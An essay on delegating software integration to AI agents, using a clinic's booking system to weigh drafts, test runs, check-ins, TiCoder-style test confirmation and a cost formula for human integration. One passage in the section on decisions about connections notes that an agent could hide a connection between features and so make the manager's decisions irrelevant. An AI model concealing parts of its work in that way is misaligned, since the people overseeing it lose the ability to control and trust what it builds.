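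They gave colleagues what Petridis et al. call a compass, a goal and the freedom to find a route to it. They gave AI "railway tracks", such as output templates, lists of sources to consult and points at which it had to stop and ask. One software engineer feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would understand that the project needed something simple. A designer compared delegating to steering a Mars rover, because it takes so long to discover that a command was wrong.

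The participants wanted AI to behave like a colleague only in some ways. They liked being able to give it thousands of files and blunt instructions without worrying about its feelings. But they also wanted it to question their goals before starting, partly because, as one of them said, people often lack a clear picture of what they want. Some asked for regular check-ins to slow the AI down so they could keep up.

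Petridis and colleagues propose three ways to meet these needs but did not test them. Their participants were also too few and too expert to represent people like the clinic's manager. The proposals are useful mainly because each lets a person react to something before the agent finishes the job.

The agent can show a rough draft of the result, either a sketch of the whole or a finished sample of one piece, depending on what is unclear. At the clinic, the agent might draw the path of a cancelled appointment from the diary to the waiting list, or write one complete reminder text. The manager deletes what she dislikes and comments on the rest. The agent marks where it was unsure and shows alternatives, so that she does not settle on its first idea too quickly.

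In a test run, the agent does a small version of the whole job. It could build a crude system for one doctor, one day and twenty invented patients, with all eight features connected. If the run includes a patient who cancels after the system has queued its texts, the manager can see what happens without having to think of that situation herself. A test run shows the connections between features better than a polished draft of one feature does, but it cannot reveal that real doctors overrun by an hour.

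At a check-in, the agent asks the manager for a decision. Before starting, the two agree on which milestones and kinds of uncertainty should trigger one. The agent can keep working while it waits. For example, if it doesn't know whether a patient who turns down two offers should lose her place on the waiting list, it can prepare both versions for the manager to compare. Luo and Ding's model suggests putting some check-ins early. They also need to be rare enough that the manager still pays attention to them.

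### Confirming tests one by one

A manager who cannot write a rule can often say what should happen in a particular case. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) proposes using such judgements to translate what a person wants into specifications that a computer can check. The simplest are tests with a given input and expected output. Others are conditions that a program checks whenever it runs, or mathematical statements that software can prove for every possible input. The most complete specifications are written in specialised languages, and a computer can generate correct code from them.

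A system called TiCoder works at the simple end. It goes through these steps:

1. The user describes a program in ordinary words.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
3. TiCoder looks for tests on which the candidates give different results.
4. The user says whether the expected result in each test is right, wrong or undefined.
5. TiCoder runs the candidates and discards those that contradict the answers.

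In Lahiri's example, the user asks for the elements that two lists share. For the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, TiCoder asks whether the answer should be 2, 2. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. The user may never have thought about duplicates before seeing the question.

In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they found the work less mentally demanding with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it shows little about whole systems. The tests that users approve also remain useful afterwards, because a computer can rerun them whenever the code changes.

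At the clinic, TiCoder's approach might produce this question: "Ms Ito cancels at nine and Mr Brandt takes her slot ten minutes later. Should she pay?" If each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates, three questions would be enough to choose among eight fee rules. But the method only produces questions on which the candidates differ. If every candidate charged for all same-day cancellations, the question about Ms Ito would never come up. The manager might also form her view on the spot, so it would be better to let her answer "not yet decided" than to treat every reply as a fixed requirement.

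Experts can approve a specification that permits useless results. In an example Lahiri describes, expert reviewers had rated a specification for the shared-elements program as strong. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates, but an empty result always satisfied it. An automated check found the fault. The clinic could make the same mistake with the rule "every reminder must go to a patient with an appointment", because software that never sends a reminder follows it.

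Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. A computer can help test both by changing the expected results and checking whether the specification rejects the changed versions. The computer still needs some results that a person has confirmed because, as Lahiri accepts, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct.

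### Short specifications and decisions about connections

The manager could also start by writing a single page, instead of a full specification, on whom the system serves, what must never happen and what the agent may access. The agent builds a version and returns it with a list of the choices it made. She moves the choices she cares about onto the page, corrects them and adds her reasons. The agent then builds the next version from the revised page in a fresh session, which avoids some of the forgetting that researchers have seen in long conversations. Whoever runs the clinic after her can also read her reasons on the page.

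One of the professionals Petridis and colleagues interviewed disliked the "finality" of a long specification written at the start. A page she expects to revise avoids that finality. But the agent's list may still leave out choices the agent made without identifying them as choices.

Under the narrowest form of human integration, the manager decides only what happens between features. The agent designs the inside of each feature and then lists everything that passes from one to another, such as the message that tells the waiting list about a cancellation. For each item she decides:

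- what event sets it off, and how soon the other feature must respond
- which feature prevails if they conflict
- whether it can charge money, contact a patient or reveal private information

The agent then connects the features and shows her the result in a test run. This way she spends most of her time on cases like the late fee, and the agent can test the features together.

She could still miss something she cares about inside a feature, such as the tone of a reminder. She also depends on the agent for the list of connections, so an agent that did not build the system should check whether any are missing. This arrangement mainly protects quality. It gives her less control than it appears to, because an agent that hid one connection could make the rest of her decisions irrelevant.

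### Could a free worker do it?

Knowing why delegation might fail helps in deciding who should integrate. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern proposes asking whether an intelligent person could do the task if they worked for free, had no memory of the job, and communicated only by email. If that person could not do it either, the obstacle is probably not a lack of intelligence in the AI.

Gwern's example is a short essay on why cats suddenly bite people who are stroking them. The idea was simple and the models of the time could already supply the relevant facts, but feedback from several models contributed less than 5% of the essay's value. They had no access to Gwern's notes, earlier essays or website. Gwern would gladly have paid $100 for a system that took a one-sentence idea and returned a finished draft in the right place, ready to edit or approve. That would be full delegation with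 a review at the end, and the main obstacle to it was missing context.

The models in this example are old, but the test still separates two kinds of problem at the clinic. A free worker could not write good reminders without seeing the manager's previous letters. The manager can fix this by sharing them, which would help an agent too. The worker also could not say whether Ms Ito should pay, and more access would not help, because nobody at the clinic has decided.

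Answering yes to Gwern's question is not enough to justify delegation, because a free worker might convert the clinic's records perfectly and also copy them for someone else.

### Four conditions for choosing

A simple comparison shows what else matters. Human integration is worth its cost when

c × h < (p − q) × L

where h is the number of extra hours it takes the manager, c is what an hour of her time is worth, and L is the harm that a serious mistake would do. The chance of such a mistake is p if the agent integrates and q if she does. If her 20 hours are worth $50 each and a mistake would cost $5,000, integrating must lower its probability by more than 20 percentage points. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real project, but the formula shows which facts about a task should change the decision.

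A good executable check lowers p because the agent can use it to find and repair its own mistakes. That is why agents could assemble the translated version of Bun. But the check has to cover what the manager cares about, and tests the agent writes itself may repeat its wrong guesses.

The value of human integration depends on the kind of tacit intent involved. If people's intent is obvious, keeping the integration step gains little. If they know what they want but cannot put it into words, they should judge the drafts, but somebody else can assemble them. If they have not yet worked out what they want, they should make the important connections themselves, or at least see the choices before the agent settles them. If they disagree with each other, they should settle the dispute before anyone builds much, because good integration cannot resolve it.

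**L is small when mistakes can be reversed.** Suppose the software sends two patients a day a reminder for an appointment they have cancelled, and each mistake takes a receptionist ten minutes to sort out. These mistakes would take 60 working days to use up 20 hours, and patients would probably report the fault within a week. If that were the only risk, delegating and repairing the fault later would take less time. But nobody can undo a text that reveals someone is seeing an addiction specialist. L should also include harm to patients, even if the clinic would never have to pay for it.

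If the person can't judge the parts, q is close to p, and the hours she spends integrating them achieve little. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions offers some evidence. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task met its strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for more knowledgeable users. Expertise here meant understanding the task, which did not require being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, managers succeeded about as often as software engineers.

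The clinic's manager could therefore be an expert on waiting lists and a novice at security. The evidence is imperfect because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. Users who explain themselves clearly may look more expert and also confirm more often that the result was right. Still, the evidence supports leaving the code to a security engineer.

How much each condition matters depends on the case. If a mistake would be severe and permanent, a person should decide whether to accept the result before it reaches patients, even when automatic checks are good. If the manager can't judge the result, she needs someone who can, because spending more time on it herself would not help.

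### Three features of the clinic's system

The conditions lead to different arrangements for different features.

| | Converting old records | Reminder texts | Late cancellation fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable check | Nearly complete | For timing, not tone | None until people agree on a rule |
| Tacit intent | Little, mostly obvious | Mostly wordless | Unformed and disputed |
| Can the clinic reverse a mistake? | Yes, if it keeps the old file | It can apologise but not unsend a text | It can refund money but may lose patients |
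| Can the manager judge it? | Only a sample | Yes | Yes, once she sees cases |
| Who should integrate | The agent | The agent, using examples and tests she confirms | The manager |

An agent can convert the old records without her. It can check its work by counting the records, comparing every field with the original, and converting the new file back to see whether it matches. Converting back would not catch a mistake that both conversions share, such as swapping two telephone numbers and then swapping them back, so she should also look up a dozen patients she knows well. Because the agent handles every patient's record, it should work offline on a copy, and the clinic should keep the original file.

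Reminder texts suit an arrangement between human integration and full delegation. The manager gives the agent some old letters and sorts thirty drafts by whether she would send them. She then confirms tests one at a time, including one in which a patient cancels after the nightly run. The agent connects the reminders to the diary and does a test run with invented patients. Because nobody can unsend a text, the agent gets no access to real phone numbers until she accepts the result. She spends perhaps two hours on this and doesn't need to know how the queue works.

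Late cancellation fees are worth much more of her time, because they involve three features and nobody has decided when they would be fair. She should first get the owner and the doctors to agree on what the fee is for. An agent could then build two or three versions while she decides which events lead to a charge and what happens when someone else takes the slot.

The clinic could run the chosen version for a month, recording each fee without charging it. She would then have a list of real patients who would have paid, and she might find that half of them had cancelled early enough for the waiting list to fill their slots. She and the owner could revise the rule before anyone was charged. Once they agreed, she could write the rule down and turn the month's cases into tests. An agent could then make most later changes to the feature without her.
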